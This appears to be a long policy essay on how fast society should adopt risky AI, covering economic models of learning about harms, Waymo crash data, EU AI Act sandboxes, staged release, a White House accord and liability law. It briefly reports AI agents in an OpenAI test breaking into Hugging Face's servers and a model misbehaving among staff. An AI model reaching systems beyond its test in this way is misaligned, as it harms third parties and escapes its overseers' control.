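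People in this economy learn by waiting. In the working paper of the same title, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that if a disaster is coming, it arrives at random at a constant rate λ, however few sectors use the technology. Every year without one is therefore good news. If people start with a probability μ₀ that a disaster is coming, then after t quiet years the probability is

μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀).

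Suppose a new technology has a 40 percent chance of being harmful and, if it is, a disaster occurs at a rate of 0.1 a year. If no disaster occurs, the probability that it is harmful falls to about 20 percent after ten years and 8 percent after twenty. A sector should switch to the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it if it proves harmful. Sectors where misuse would do little damage switch first. Under reasonable conditions, adoption starts slowly and speeds up only when people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

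Acemoglu and Lensman also find that society should often adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. They assume that damage grows with the technology's power, since a better AI system also writes better disinformation. Suppose people discount the future at 5 percent a year, and a disaster would do lasting damage that starts at $1 billion a year and grows at the same rate as the technology. The present value of that damage is about $33 billion at 2 percent growth and $100 billion at 4 percent. Delaying adoption by a year loses about 3 percent of the present value of the benefits at 2 percent growth, but only 1 percent at 4 percent growth. Faster growth therefore increases the damage from a permanent mistake and reduces the share of benefits lost to a short delay. The result requires damage larger than the technology's benefits, and it may not hold early on, when faster growth also widens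 the new technology's advantage over the old one.

In this model, private firms adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct this with a different tax for each sector. If it can't set such taxes, it may still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

The weak point in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is the assumption that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. They adopt it mostly for simplicity, and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a full rollout. That is plausible for disinformation, which researchers can study with a few test accounts. But finding out how five years with a chatbot tutor affects children's reading requires some children to use one for that long.

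### Information that comes only from use

In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), the economist Joshua Gans makes the opposite assumption, that harms come to light only through real use. He argues that regulators then usually have a reason to speed up adoption. According to Economic Policy's summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, this reverses the case for precaution.

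Gans (2024), a conference draft of the same paper, models two periods. Using the technology at full scale brings a benefit b in each period. With probability μ the technology is harmful, and full use then also does damage d, which is greater than b. A planner who cares about everybody values the second period at a fraction δ of the first and can use the technology at any scale x between 0 and 1. If the technology is harmful, the chance that the harm shows before the second period is also x, so a planner who doesn't use it learns nothing.

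Take a benefit of 1, damage of 3, a discount factor δ of 0.9 and a 0.4 chance of harm. One period of full use is then worth, on average,

1 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.2.

A planner who could never learn anything would not start. But suppose that the planner can stop after the first period. There is a 0.6 chance that the technology proves harmless and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period, and otherwise the planner withdraws it and gets nothing. A full trial is worth

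−0.2 + (0.9 × 0.6 × 1) = +0.34.

If nobody can withdraw the technology, the planner gets the average result twice:

−0.2 + (0.9 × −0.2) = −0.38.

If time alone would reveal the truth, without anyone using the technology, the planner can avoid the first-period loss and still collect the 0.54 expected from the second period.

| What the planner does | How harm comes to light | Can use be undone? | Expected value |
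|---|---|---|---|
| Never tries | – | – | 0 |
| Full trial | Through use | Yes | +0.34 |
| Full adoption | Through use | No | −0.38 |
| Waits one period | With time | Either | +0.54 |
| Trial at one-tenth scale | Through use, as clearly as at full scale | Yes | +0.52 |

The same technology, with the same chance of harm, can be worth trying at once, worth waiting for, or not worth trying at all.

The payoffs also give the highest chance of harm at which a reversible full trial is worthwhile, (1 + δ)b / (d + δb), or about 49 percent with these numbers. Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the limit to 90 percent. That can't be right, because at a 60 percent chance of harm the trial has an expected payoff of −0.44. It is safer to work out the thresholds from the payoffs, or check them in the published version, before using them.

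A trial can be worth running even if it is irreversible. With a 30 percent chance of harm, the planner expects to gain even without learning anything, but does best by limiting first-period use to about 59 percent of full scale, because that use can't be undone if bad news arrives. With a 35 percent chance, one period of use has a small expected loss, yet an irreversible trial at 46 percent of full scale is worth about +0.09 because good news would justify full use later. At 40 percent, every irreversible trial has an expected loss.

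Laboratory research can be better than a full public trial even if it is imperfect. In the example, waiting is worth more than the reversible trial as long as researchers have at least a 72 percent chance of detecting a real harm. But if the chance of harm were low enough that immediate use would do more good than harm on average, and people could undo that use, there would be no reason to wait even for perfect research.

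Gans thinks laboratories work well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same in use as in tests. He trusts them less where people adapt to the technology. Generative AI makes students' work harder to assess, which may demotivate them, but over several years it may also give them new ways to learn. A short test would catch only the first effect. Tests can also miss harm, since a social media algorithm may look harmless in a test but change how people behave after release.

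Gans assumes a planner who can stop without losing anything, which real regulators seldom can. He notes that by the time a harm appears, developers may have pursued one design so far that nobody has a safer one ready. He recommends paying for research on neglected designs so that regulators have something to switch to. He also points out that spending on protection, such as better computer security, can reduce the reason to hurry, because discovering a harm early is worth less if the harm would do less damage.

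### How small a trial can be

The case for fast adoption depends heavily on assuming that information grows in proportion to use. A trial at one-tenth scale then has only a 10 percent chance of exposing a real harm. If nothing goes wrong, the planner's estimate of the chance of harm falls from 40 to 37.5 percent, which is still too high to continue. The planner has lost 0.02 without changing any decision. A trial would have to exceed about 35 percent of full scale to be worth running.

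Now suppose that the small trial reveals as much as a full one. It is worth

(0.1 × −0.2) + 0.54 = +0.52,

almost as much as free information. Even if the people in the trial could never give the technology up, it would be worth about 0.45, because only a tenth of the possible damage would continue. A small, informative trial does most of the work of reversibility.

Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on how common the harm is. If a chatbot seriously misleads one user in 1,000, a trial with 10,000 users should produce about ten cases. If it seriously misleads one in a million, the same trial has a 1 percent chance of producing any. A trial with a million users would have a 63 percent chance, but investigators would still have to trace the harm to the chatbot. Some harms also arise only when many people use AI. Employers may stop trusting school grades if every pupil uses AI to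 write essays, but they won't if only a tenth do.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, favour a two-stage decision. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a limited experiment. If it chooses the experiment, it uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the system or must withdraw it. This approach suits frequent harms better than rare ones.

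### A cap on growth

People learn about the harms of most AI systems partly by using them and partly as time passes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, because it escapes some of the harm or collects more than its share of the gains. The regulator has some evidence about the danger but doesn't know what else the firm knows, or how far the firm's interests differ from the public's.

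Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an "adaptive speed limit". The regulator uses its own evidence to work out how fast it would scale up the technology, and forbids the firm to go faster. It revises the cap as evidence arrives and charges nothing for growth below it. For example, it might let a company offer an AI agent to 10,000 customers in the first quarter and 100,000 in the second. If a serious fault appeared in the first quarter, the regulator could keep the cap at 10,000 for the second.

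They prove that this rule gives the best worst-case guarantee, meaning that no other rule does better when the firm's knowledge and interests are whatever would be worst for the public. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, the public does at least as well as if the regulator had chosen the speed directly. If the firm knows more, it may choose to stay below the cap. A firm that likes risk more than society does will slow down only when society would have done the same with the same information, so on average its private knowledge doesn't leave the public worse off.

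Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would always want to keep. This matters because a firm that expects the regulator to change the rule may grow faster or slower to influence the new one.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the regulator's evidence and on how it measures scale. A limit on customers wouldn't have contained the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since they had no customers. The model also leaves out developers that may already be more cautious than the public would like because they fear blame. A cap on speed wouldn't encourage them to move faster.

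The theory also does not show that a cap is needed now. In June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems seemed premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm.

### Self-driving cars, forecast and record

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND tried to count the deaths that delaying self-driving cars would cause. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), they ran 500 scenarios, varying how fast people bought the cars and how fast the cars improved. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives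 in the long run in every scenario. In the short run, it did so in nearly all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

In one comparison, cars that are 10 percent safer go on sale in the United States in 2020, become about 90 percent safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators instead insist on nearly perfect cars and sales begin in 2040, the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070, about 520,000 fewer.

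This was a forecast, and its starting date was wrong, because nobody could buy such a car in 2020. Kalra and Groves also assumed that the first cars would be safer than human drivers. That assumption removes the hardest part of the problem, which is weighing the expected harm of a trial against what people learn from it. In practice, officials have to decide before they know whether a new car is safer, and Kalra said there was no accepted way to tell.

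Kalra thought the right time to release self-driving cars was probably after they became slightly better than human drivers but before they were nearly perfect. She warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than anything else. RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, and said that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report.

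The forecast can now be compared with an actual record, though mostly for one company. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports Waymo's figures for 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over that distance, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. It puts the differences at 841 and 55 crashes, which implies roughly 185 injury crashes instead of 1,026, and three serious ones instead of 58. Three months earlier, Waymo (2026) had published very similar percentages for 220 million miles.

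Clubic explains that Waymo estimates the figures for human drivers from police reports and applies a 32 percent correction to injury crashes, because drivers don't report all of them. The correction is reasonable, but it makes Waymo look better. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be around three quarters instead of 82 percent, so the main result doesn't depend on it.

Independent researchers have found a similar advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind drivers usually report to the police. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. It also reports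 that the overall crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The whole comparison is based on 64 crashes, according to Carrier Management (2026), and researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes a driver would have reported.

Raw crash counts look much more alarming. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) says Waymo reported 797 crashes to the federal government in six months, under rules that count any physical contact with a vehicle, person or object. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found 69 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 by early October 2026. More than 80 percent of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent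 injury, and in 82 of them the Waymo was standing still. Waymo had also put more cars on the road, so the rise doesn't show that each car became more dangerous.

Critics have better objections than those based on raw counts. Infobae reports the argument that comparing new cars full of sensors with an average mix of old cars and distracted drivers mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that overall averages can serve as publicity and make rare failures and traffic jams look unimportant. Officials deciding whether to admit robotaxis can still use the comparison with today's drivers, since robotaxis would replace those drivers.

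Nobody can yet say much about deaths. At the 2016 national rate of about 37,000 deaths over some 3 trillion miles, 271 million miles would produce around three deaths. A fleet only 10 percent safer would have about a one-in-five chance of at most one death over that distance. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, in San Francisco, Dallas and Arizona, and says Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

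If the injury figures hold, the choice that Kalra and Groves described no longer applies to Waymo, because by that measure its cars already pass the 75 percent test they considered strict. Waymo did this with about 4,000 vehicles, without the mass sales that Kalra and Groves expected to drive improvement. This favours limited trials over both a ban and a general release, at least for a product that produces plenty of data from each trip.

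Wide use still exposes faults that earlier driving missed, and developers may not fix them at the first attempt. Waymo's cars sometimes passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The company said it had fixed the software in all affected cars by November 2025, but most of the violations came after that date, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. On 9 November 2026 the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. In Gans's model a planner who sees harm stops it at once, but Waymo's cars stayed on the road while the company was still fixing the fault.

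### Time for safety research

Waiting can also give researchers time to make a technology less dangerous. The economist Li Gan models this possibility in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which examines two promises a government might make about advanced AI. One is to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling, to protect the public. The other is to let development fall no more than a set number of months behind, so that a rival country doesn't take the lead. A government may be unable to keep both promises, because nobody knows how much protection a month of safety research provides.

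Gan separates the danger of operating a powerful system, which grows with every month of use, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how far capability advances. Slower development increases the first danger and leaves the second unchanged. If operating a system carried a 1 percent risk each month, spreading the same progress over twenty months instead of ten would raise the operating risk from about 10 to 18 percent. Slowing down reduces the total risk only if researchers use the extra time to make systems safer.

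Gan's numerical scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the government allows up to 12 months of delay. Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling permits, so researchers have to halve the danger nearly six times. If a developer devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 available. But if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet the danger ceiling without exceeding the allowed delay.

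He also tests a policy he calls "learn-then-replay", in which the developer spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its original development path. Computing power grows fourfold during that year, so the developer needs only an eighth of it for development instead of half, and can spend the rest on more safety research. Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that level, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

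These percentages are based on judgment. The 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, while surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians of 5 to 10 percent. He shows that a lower starting risk leaves his productivity thresholds unchanged if the government tightens the ceiling in proportion. If the government instead left the ceiling where it was and the starting risk were 10 percent, researchers would need only about six months to make the final system safe enough, and safety research a fifth as productive as assumed could be enough. Gan also assumes that the developer obeys the rule.

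In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom considers when to build AI that far exceeds human abilities. He looks at the interests of people now alive, who will otherwise die of old age or disease, and compares the decision to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Under many assumptions, he favours moving quickly until the system is nearly ready, then pausing briefly before full use. Gan credits Bostrom with a model in which a later pause can be worth more than an early one.

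Suppose, to simplify, that superintelligence would either kill everyone or end death from disease and ageing. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent today, someone alive now has a 90 percent chance of surviving an immediate launch. If a year's delay would cut the risk to 9 percent, her chance rises to 0.9925 × 0.91, or 90.3 percent, so the delay is worth it. If the risk falls only to 9.5 percent, her chance drops to 89.8 percent. Including future generations would justify a much longer wait, because extinction would prevent them from ever living, while the deaths during a delay would not affect them. Society also couldn't learn from a catastrophic first launch, because nobody would survive it.

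### Who gains, who loses and who finds out

The planner in these models adds up everyone's gains and losses. Suppose a developer in the two-period example collects all the benefits and other people suffer all the damage. The full trial's +0.34 then consists of +1.54 for the developer and −1.20 for everyone else. The total is the same whether or not the developer compensates them.

Gans's case for moving quickly also depends on accountability, because that calculation assumes that somebody makes the developer stop when harm appears. The developer would rather continue, since it earns 1 in the second period whether or not the technology hurts others. If nobody stops it, the developer gets 1.90 and the others lose 2.28, for a total of −0.38, the same as for a technology that nobody can withdraw. So a chatbot that its owner could switch off in an hour counts as reversible in this argument only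 if the owner has a reason to switch it off or somebody else has the power to make the owner do so.

The planner also has a single estimate of the chance of harm, whereas much of the political dispute is about that estimate. The same calculation values the full trial at +1.51 for a developer who puts the chance at 10 percent and at −0.44 for a critic who puts it at 60 percent. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for different beliefs, and find that taxes on harm then fail to produce the best outcome because the regulator can't observe what developers expect. Even people who agree on the odds may reject a worthwhile trial if they have to decide by vote.

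None of this settles whether the people at risk have agreed to the trial. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the level of the speed limit, and who sets it, to democratic debate. A regulator following their theory would still need political contestation, or something like it, to decide how much risk to allow.

Learning also benefits society less if developers keep their results secret. Suppose two companies are considering the same technology, and one tries it first. If it publishes the result, the other can wait and gain 0.54 without running a trial, for a total of 0.34 + 0.54 = 0.88. If it keeps the result secret, the second company has to run its own trial, and the total is 0.68. But publication also gives each company a reason to let the other go first, like the states that wait for a neighbour to pay for an experiment.

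This loss has happened with robotaxis. IIHS had reports of crashes that a driver would probably have reported to the police, 50 involving Cruise's cars and 10 involving those of Amazon's Zoox. But Carrier Management notes that mileage data were available only for Waymo. Although Cruise and Zoox had tested their cars on public roads, the researchers could not calculate whether either company's cars crashed more or less often than human drivers.

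## Rules for trials that are meant to be both quick and accountable

Accountability rules can delay a trial only slightly or a great deal, depending on how legislators write them. Cruise and Zoox could have published their mileage without postponing any trips, but a rule requiring permission for every software update would have held up most of their work. Five questions help to compare such rules: who can stop a trial, whether the people exposed agreed to it, who pays for harm, whether anyone publishes the results, and how much delay the rule adds.

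### Sixteen conditions for an acceptable experiment

Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know what it will do to society. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is hard. Van de Poel proposes introducing the technology gradually, watching its effects and correcting it along the way. To work out when this is acceptable, he takes the requirements of three codes for research on human beings (the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American Common Rule) and adapts them to technology.

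He ended up with sixteen conditions, seven of which are about avoiding harm. Developers should first use other reasonable ways of learning, such as laboratory tests. They should monitor the trial, be able and willing to change or stop it, contain its risks, and scale it up deliberately. They should also avoid locking society into one design or weakening its capacity to recover from surprises. Two more conditions require a reasonable prospect of social benefit and a clear division of responsibilities. Four protect autonomy. Developers should inform the people exposed and let them influence the trial and withdraw from it, and a democratically legitimate body should approve it. The last three call for protecting vulnerable people, sharing hazards and benefits fairly, and reversing harm or, where that is impossible, compensating for it.

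When Van de Poel adapted the medical requirements, he replaced individual consent with collective approval to avoid giving everyone a veto. He dropped the requirement that benefits outweigh risks, since nobody knows either well enough when a technology is new. He also left out the Declaration of Helsinki's duties to register a study publicly and publish its outcome. This is a serious gap for AI, because a developer could meet all sixteen conditions without disclosing its mistakes, and its rivals could then repeat them.

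The conditions could also take a long time to meet, because van de Poel sets no time limit and a critic can nearly always propose one more laboratory test before a public trial. He treats the conditions as duties that stronger moral reasons can override, and as a framework for argument rather than a checklist. This makes them flexible, but someone still has to decide when to end the argument.

Even a simple condition such as the freedom to withdraw can be hard to satisfy. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to AI at work. An employee whose manager introduces software that scores her performance may be able to avoid it only by resigning.

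### Sandboxes in the European Union

The EU's AI Act makes several of these conditions law. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, changed some details. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the old and new wording side by side.

In a regulatory sandbox under Article 57, a developer and a public authority agree on a plan to test a system for a limited time before it goes on sale. The authority explains what the law requires and watches for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the developer can't reduce a significant risk, the authority can suspend the test or end it permanently. If a test involves the public, then under Article 76, the authorities also check that it complies with Article 60, which requires consent (Article 76 is reproduced in Springlex, *Supervision of testing in real world conditions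 by market surveillance authorities*, 2024).

Authorities may not fine a developer under the AI Act if the developer follows the plan and their guidance in good faith. The developer must still pay for damage to third parties under ordinary liability law. This division is sensible because it makes honest mistakes easier to admit without leaving third parties to pay for them.

The rules on publication are weaker. When a test ends, the authority writes a report on what happened and what was learned, but can publish it only if the developer agrees. Authorities must also publish yearly reports, or abstracts of them, covering incidents and lessons. A company building a hiring system might read that a similar one went wrong in a sandbox without finding out how.

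A developer may wait up to three months for an answer to its application. It can recover some of that time later, because the officials who assess the finished product must take the sandbox report into account, aiming to speed up their assessment. Small firms normally pay nothing to take part.

Few developers can use a sandbox yet. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), in August 2025 Spain was running one, five countries were setting theirs up, four intended to, and sixteen had communicated no plans. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports that only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox in May 2026, three months before the original deadline. The Omnibus moved that deadline to 2 August 2027. It also allows the European Commission's AI Office to open its own sandbox, with priority for smaller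 companies, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

In *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) named three difficulties for governments: building capacity, coordinating with one another, and making sandboxes attractive to developers. The Omnibus may since have made the third worse. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into products, and developers gain little from protection against fines before those rules apply.

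### Testing on real people outside a sandbox

Articles 60 and 61 let a company test a high-risk system on real people without joining a sandbox. Suppose a company wants to test its software for ranking job applicants with three employers before selling it. It sends a plan to the national market surveillance authority, the body that checks products on sale, and registers the test in an EU database. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the company may begin, except in countries whose law doesn't recognise approval by silence. The test can last up to six months, or up to a year if the company explains why it needs longer.

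The company must get each applicant's informed consent before the test. It must tell her what the test is for, how long it will last, and how to have a ranking reversed or disregarded. She can refuse, or leave at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and can then have her personal data deleted. The employers must be able to reverse or ignore the software's recommendations. Inspectors may arrive unannounced. The company must report any serious incident, and must suspend the test unless it can deal with the problem immediately. It is also liable for any damage the test causes.

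These protections are stricter than those for any other AI trial considered here, but they don't cover everyone a test can hurt. If a hospital tests a system that decides how urgently patients need treatment, and the system moves a consenting patient up the queue, someone who never joined the test waits longer. Decisions can also become impossible to reverse in practice. An employer can put a wrongly rejected applicant back on its list while the job is open, but not after someone else has started work. The police may also test a system without people's consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that the test doesn't harm those people and the police delete their data afterwards.

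The Omnibus widened the range of products that companies can test in this way, according to the legislators' explanation on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law website. Article 60 originally covered a list of sensitive uses, and now also covers high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. A new Article 60a allows member states to permit tests of AI in another group of products, which includes cars and aircraft. Their rules must include informed consent and the same time limits, but they don't have to require that the AI's decisions be reversible. That is understandable, because a car that brakes late can't undo the effects. But it makes consent even more important, and pedestrians in front of the car are unlikely to have given it.

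Most trials of the most capable models fall outside these rules. Article 2(8) of the Act (Emerging Technology Observatory copy) exempts research and testing done before a system goes on sale, unless the testing is done in real-world conditions. OpenAI's July cybersecurity test arguably became a real-world test when agents reached Hugging Face's servers, but legislators wrote Article 60 for planned tests whose participants can sign a consent form.

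### What Britain's financial sandbox achieved

The best evidence about sandboxes comes from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first one in 2016 and admitted firms in successive groups. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) used this timing to estimate the sandbox's effect on fintechs, which are young companies offering new financial technology. Firms that had not yet entered but were admitted later make a better comparison than outside firms. The FCA chose them too, so using them reduces the risk of crediting the sandbox for the success of firms that would have done well anyway.

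After entering the sandbox, firms raised 15 percent more capital, and their probability of raising any rose by 50 percent. They were also more likely to survive and took out more patents. An earlier version of the study, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, attributes the extra capital to investors knowing more about a firm that the regulator had examined, and to the firm facing lower regulatory costs or less uncertainty. The timing of entry doesn't remove every bias, because a firm may apply when it is ready to look for investors, and would then raise more money in the following months even if the sandbox had no effect.

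There are reasons to doubt that an AI sandbox would do the same. British financial firms generally need the FCA's authorisation before they can serve customers, so the sandbox gave them access they would not otherwise have had. Most AI developers can release a product without anyone's permission. Admission to an AI sandbox may also be a weaker endorsement, because the FCA accepted 24 of the 69 firms that applied for its first group, whereas EU sandboxes must be open to every applicant that meets the criteria and must keep up with demand. A start-up selling medical AI to cautious hospitals might still gain a lot from a regulator's approval, but OpenAI and Anthropic can raise billions without it.

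The study also measured funding, which is the wrong outcome for this dispute. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), a summary of the same research, describes access to capital as a key objective of such sandboxes, and the British one did well by that standard. But the amount of money raised doesn't show how many customers lost savings or whether firms found their faults sooner. A payment app's mistakes mostly affect customers who signed up for it, and the firm can refund them. An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer harms someone who never signed up for it, and a refund may not undo that harm.

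### Staged release and evaluators inside the company

Developers of the most capable models have mostly relied on their own arrangements. Under staged release, a company gives a system to a small group, studies the results and then widens access. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November. In the meantime, researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found each version's texts. Texts from the largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 and those from the next largest 6.72, so releasing the largest added little to the danger of convincing fakes. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

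The episode also exposed two limits. In August, three months before OpenAI published its largest version, two Brown University graduates released a copy they had trained, so OpenAI's caution alone didn't determine when the public got the technology. OpenAI also couldn't recall a version once people had downloaded it. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw access, as OpenAI did in 2026 when a model behaved badly among its staff.

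Staged release resembles the adaptive speed limit that economists have proposed, except that the company sets the limit, with some government involvement. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the creation of a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). People in an early stage may have agreed to take part, but the people their AI agents contact have not.

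On 12 September 2026, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company can ask questions while a test is still running, whereas Wijk and colleagues could review the Hugging Face attack only afterwards.

How much evaluators achieve depends on the terms of their access. An evaluator might see a danger and be unable to warn the people exposed to it if the company can remove information from her report, as OpenAI could in that review. She could still alert the company's managers, who are best placed to stop the test, and her presence would barely delay it. The pledges have no legal force, though an order from California's governor could lead to a compulsory version.

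### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence seventeen days after Amodei's essay. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, partly to keep them out of other people's systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives their reports and makes sure somebody deals with the problems.

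The accord covers training, which most AI rules don't, and it would apply to a test like the one that reached Hugging Face. But the signatories choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document doesn't name a common auditor or specify a testing method. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. It does say that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

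The companies have since agreed to some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed at a 3 December meeting to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee review their compliance by then. A federal task force is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February. It is too early to know whether the audits will find anything.

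AI companies' record on earlier promises gives some idea of what to expect. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from them on matters such as outside testing and security. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half, and eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. Some may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders can't rely on undisclosed safeguards because they can't check them.

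### Compulsory audits and liability

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires developers of frontier models to undergo audits. Its main advantage over the accord is that a company can't abandon a legal duty when a competitor catches up. Developers don't need anyone's permission under the audit requirement to start a training run, so it should add more paperwork than delay. But an audit also can't stop a trial by itself. An auditor can report that a developer ignored its own safety plan, but the report may come too late, since the attack on Hugging Face lasted only two and a half days. Auditors can do most about weaknesses that last for months, such as the poor handling of alerts that preceded the attack. Congress could still override the law if it agreed on preemption.

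The AI LEAD Act would let developers run trials but hold them liable for the harm those trials cause. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products, so that injured people and attorneys general could sue over a defective design or a missing warning. Developers could not avoid liability by putting a waiver in their terms of service. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first, and Durbin is retiring.

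Product liability can protect third parties as well as buyers. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the Supreme Court of California allowed bystanders to sue the maker of a defective car. It reasoned that bystanders need more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect a car and choose another. People harmed by someone else's use of a chatbot need more protection for the same reason. Liability also doesn't delay the start of an AI experiment, and lawsuits can force a company to hand over documents it would never have published.

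Liability does little about harms that the victims never discover or don't survive. Courts also usually apply strict product liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, to goods a company has supplied to others. OpenAI never sold the experimental model that attacked Hugging Face, so Hugging Face might have to prove negligence instead. Where liability works, it may also deter worthwhile trials, as in the three-person example.

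### Who can afford the rules

Developers' first objection to such schemes is that they favour large firms. An audit that costs $500,000, for example, would be 5 percent of annual spending for a company that spends $10 million a year, and 0.005 percent for one that spends $10 billion. Large companies also have more influence when officials write the standards. The signatories of the White House accord plan to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. If legislators later turn those standards into law, smaller rivals will have to follow rules that six of the industry's richest companies wrote for themselves.

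Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small firms or charging them less. The EU gives small firms free and early access to sandboxes, and New York's RAISE Act applies only to large developers. An exemption makes sense if small firms run less dangerous trials. That is usually true when they train AI models but not always when they use them, since a three-person start-up can also put an AI agent on the internet.

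Article 60's 30-day wait is short for a company that wants to test hiring software for six months. It would be intolerable for a chatbot team that tries several changes a week, but Article 60 doesn't apply to most of those changes. Critics of the companies could complain that 30 days is too short. An authority with two AI specialists and forty applications may not read a plan before the deadline, and the plan would then be approved by default. A deadline therefore protects the public only if the government also pays for enough staff to review the plans.

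Critics object to the voluntary schemes because companies can drop them when they become expensive. Anthropic has already dropped its promise to pause. The September pledges came within days, while Congress has spent years arguing about AI law, which is a good reason to accept the pledges for now. But they aren't a substitute for law, because a company is most likely to abandon a pledge when it is falling behind competitors, which is also when it is most tempted to run a careless trial.

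### Whether citizens' assemblies could speak for outsiders

None of these schemes gives much say to people outside the trial. The EU's comes closest, but it gives a say only to participants. A citizens' assembly might help give outsiders a say. Organisers choose members of the public by lot so that the group resembles the population, and pay or invite experts and advocates on different sides to brief them. The members then discuss the question for several days and make recommendations.

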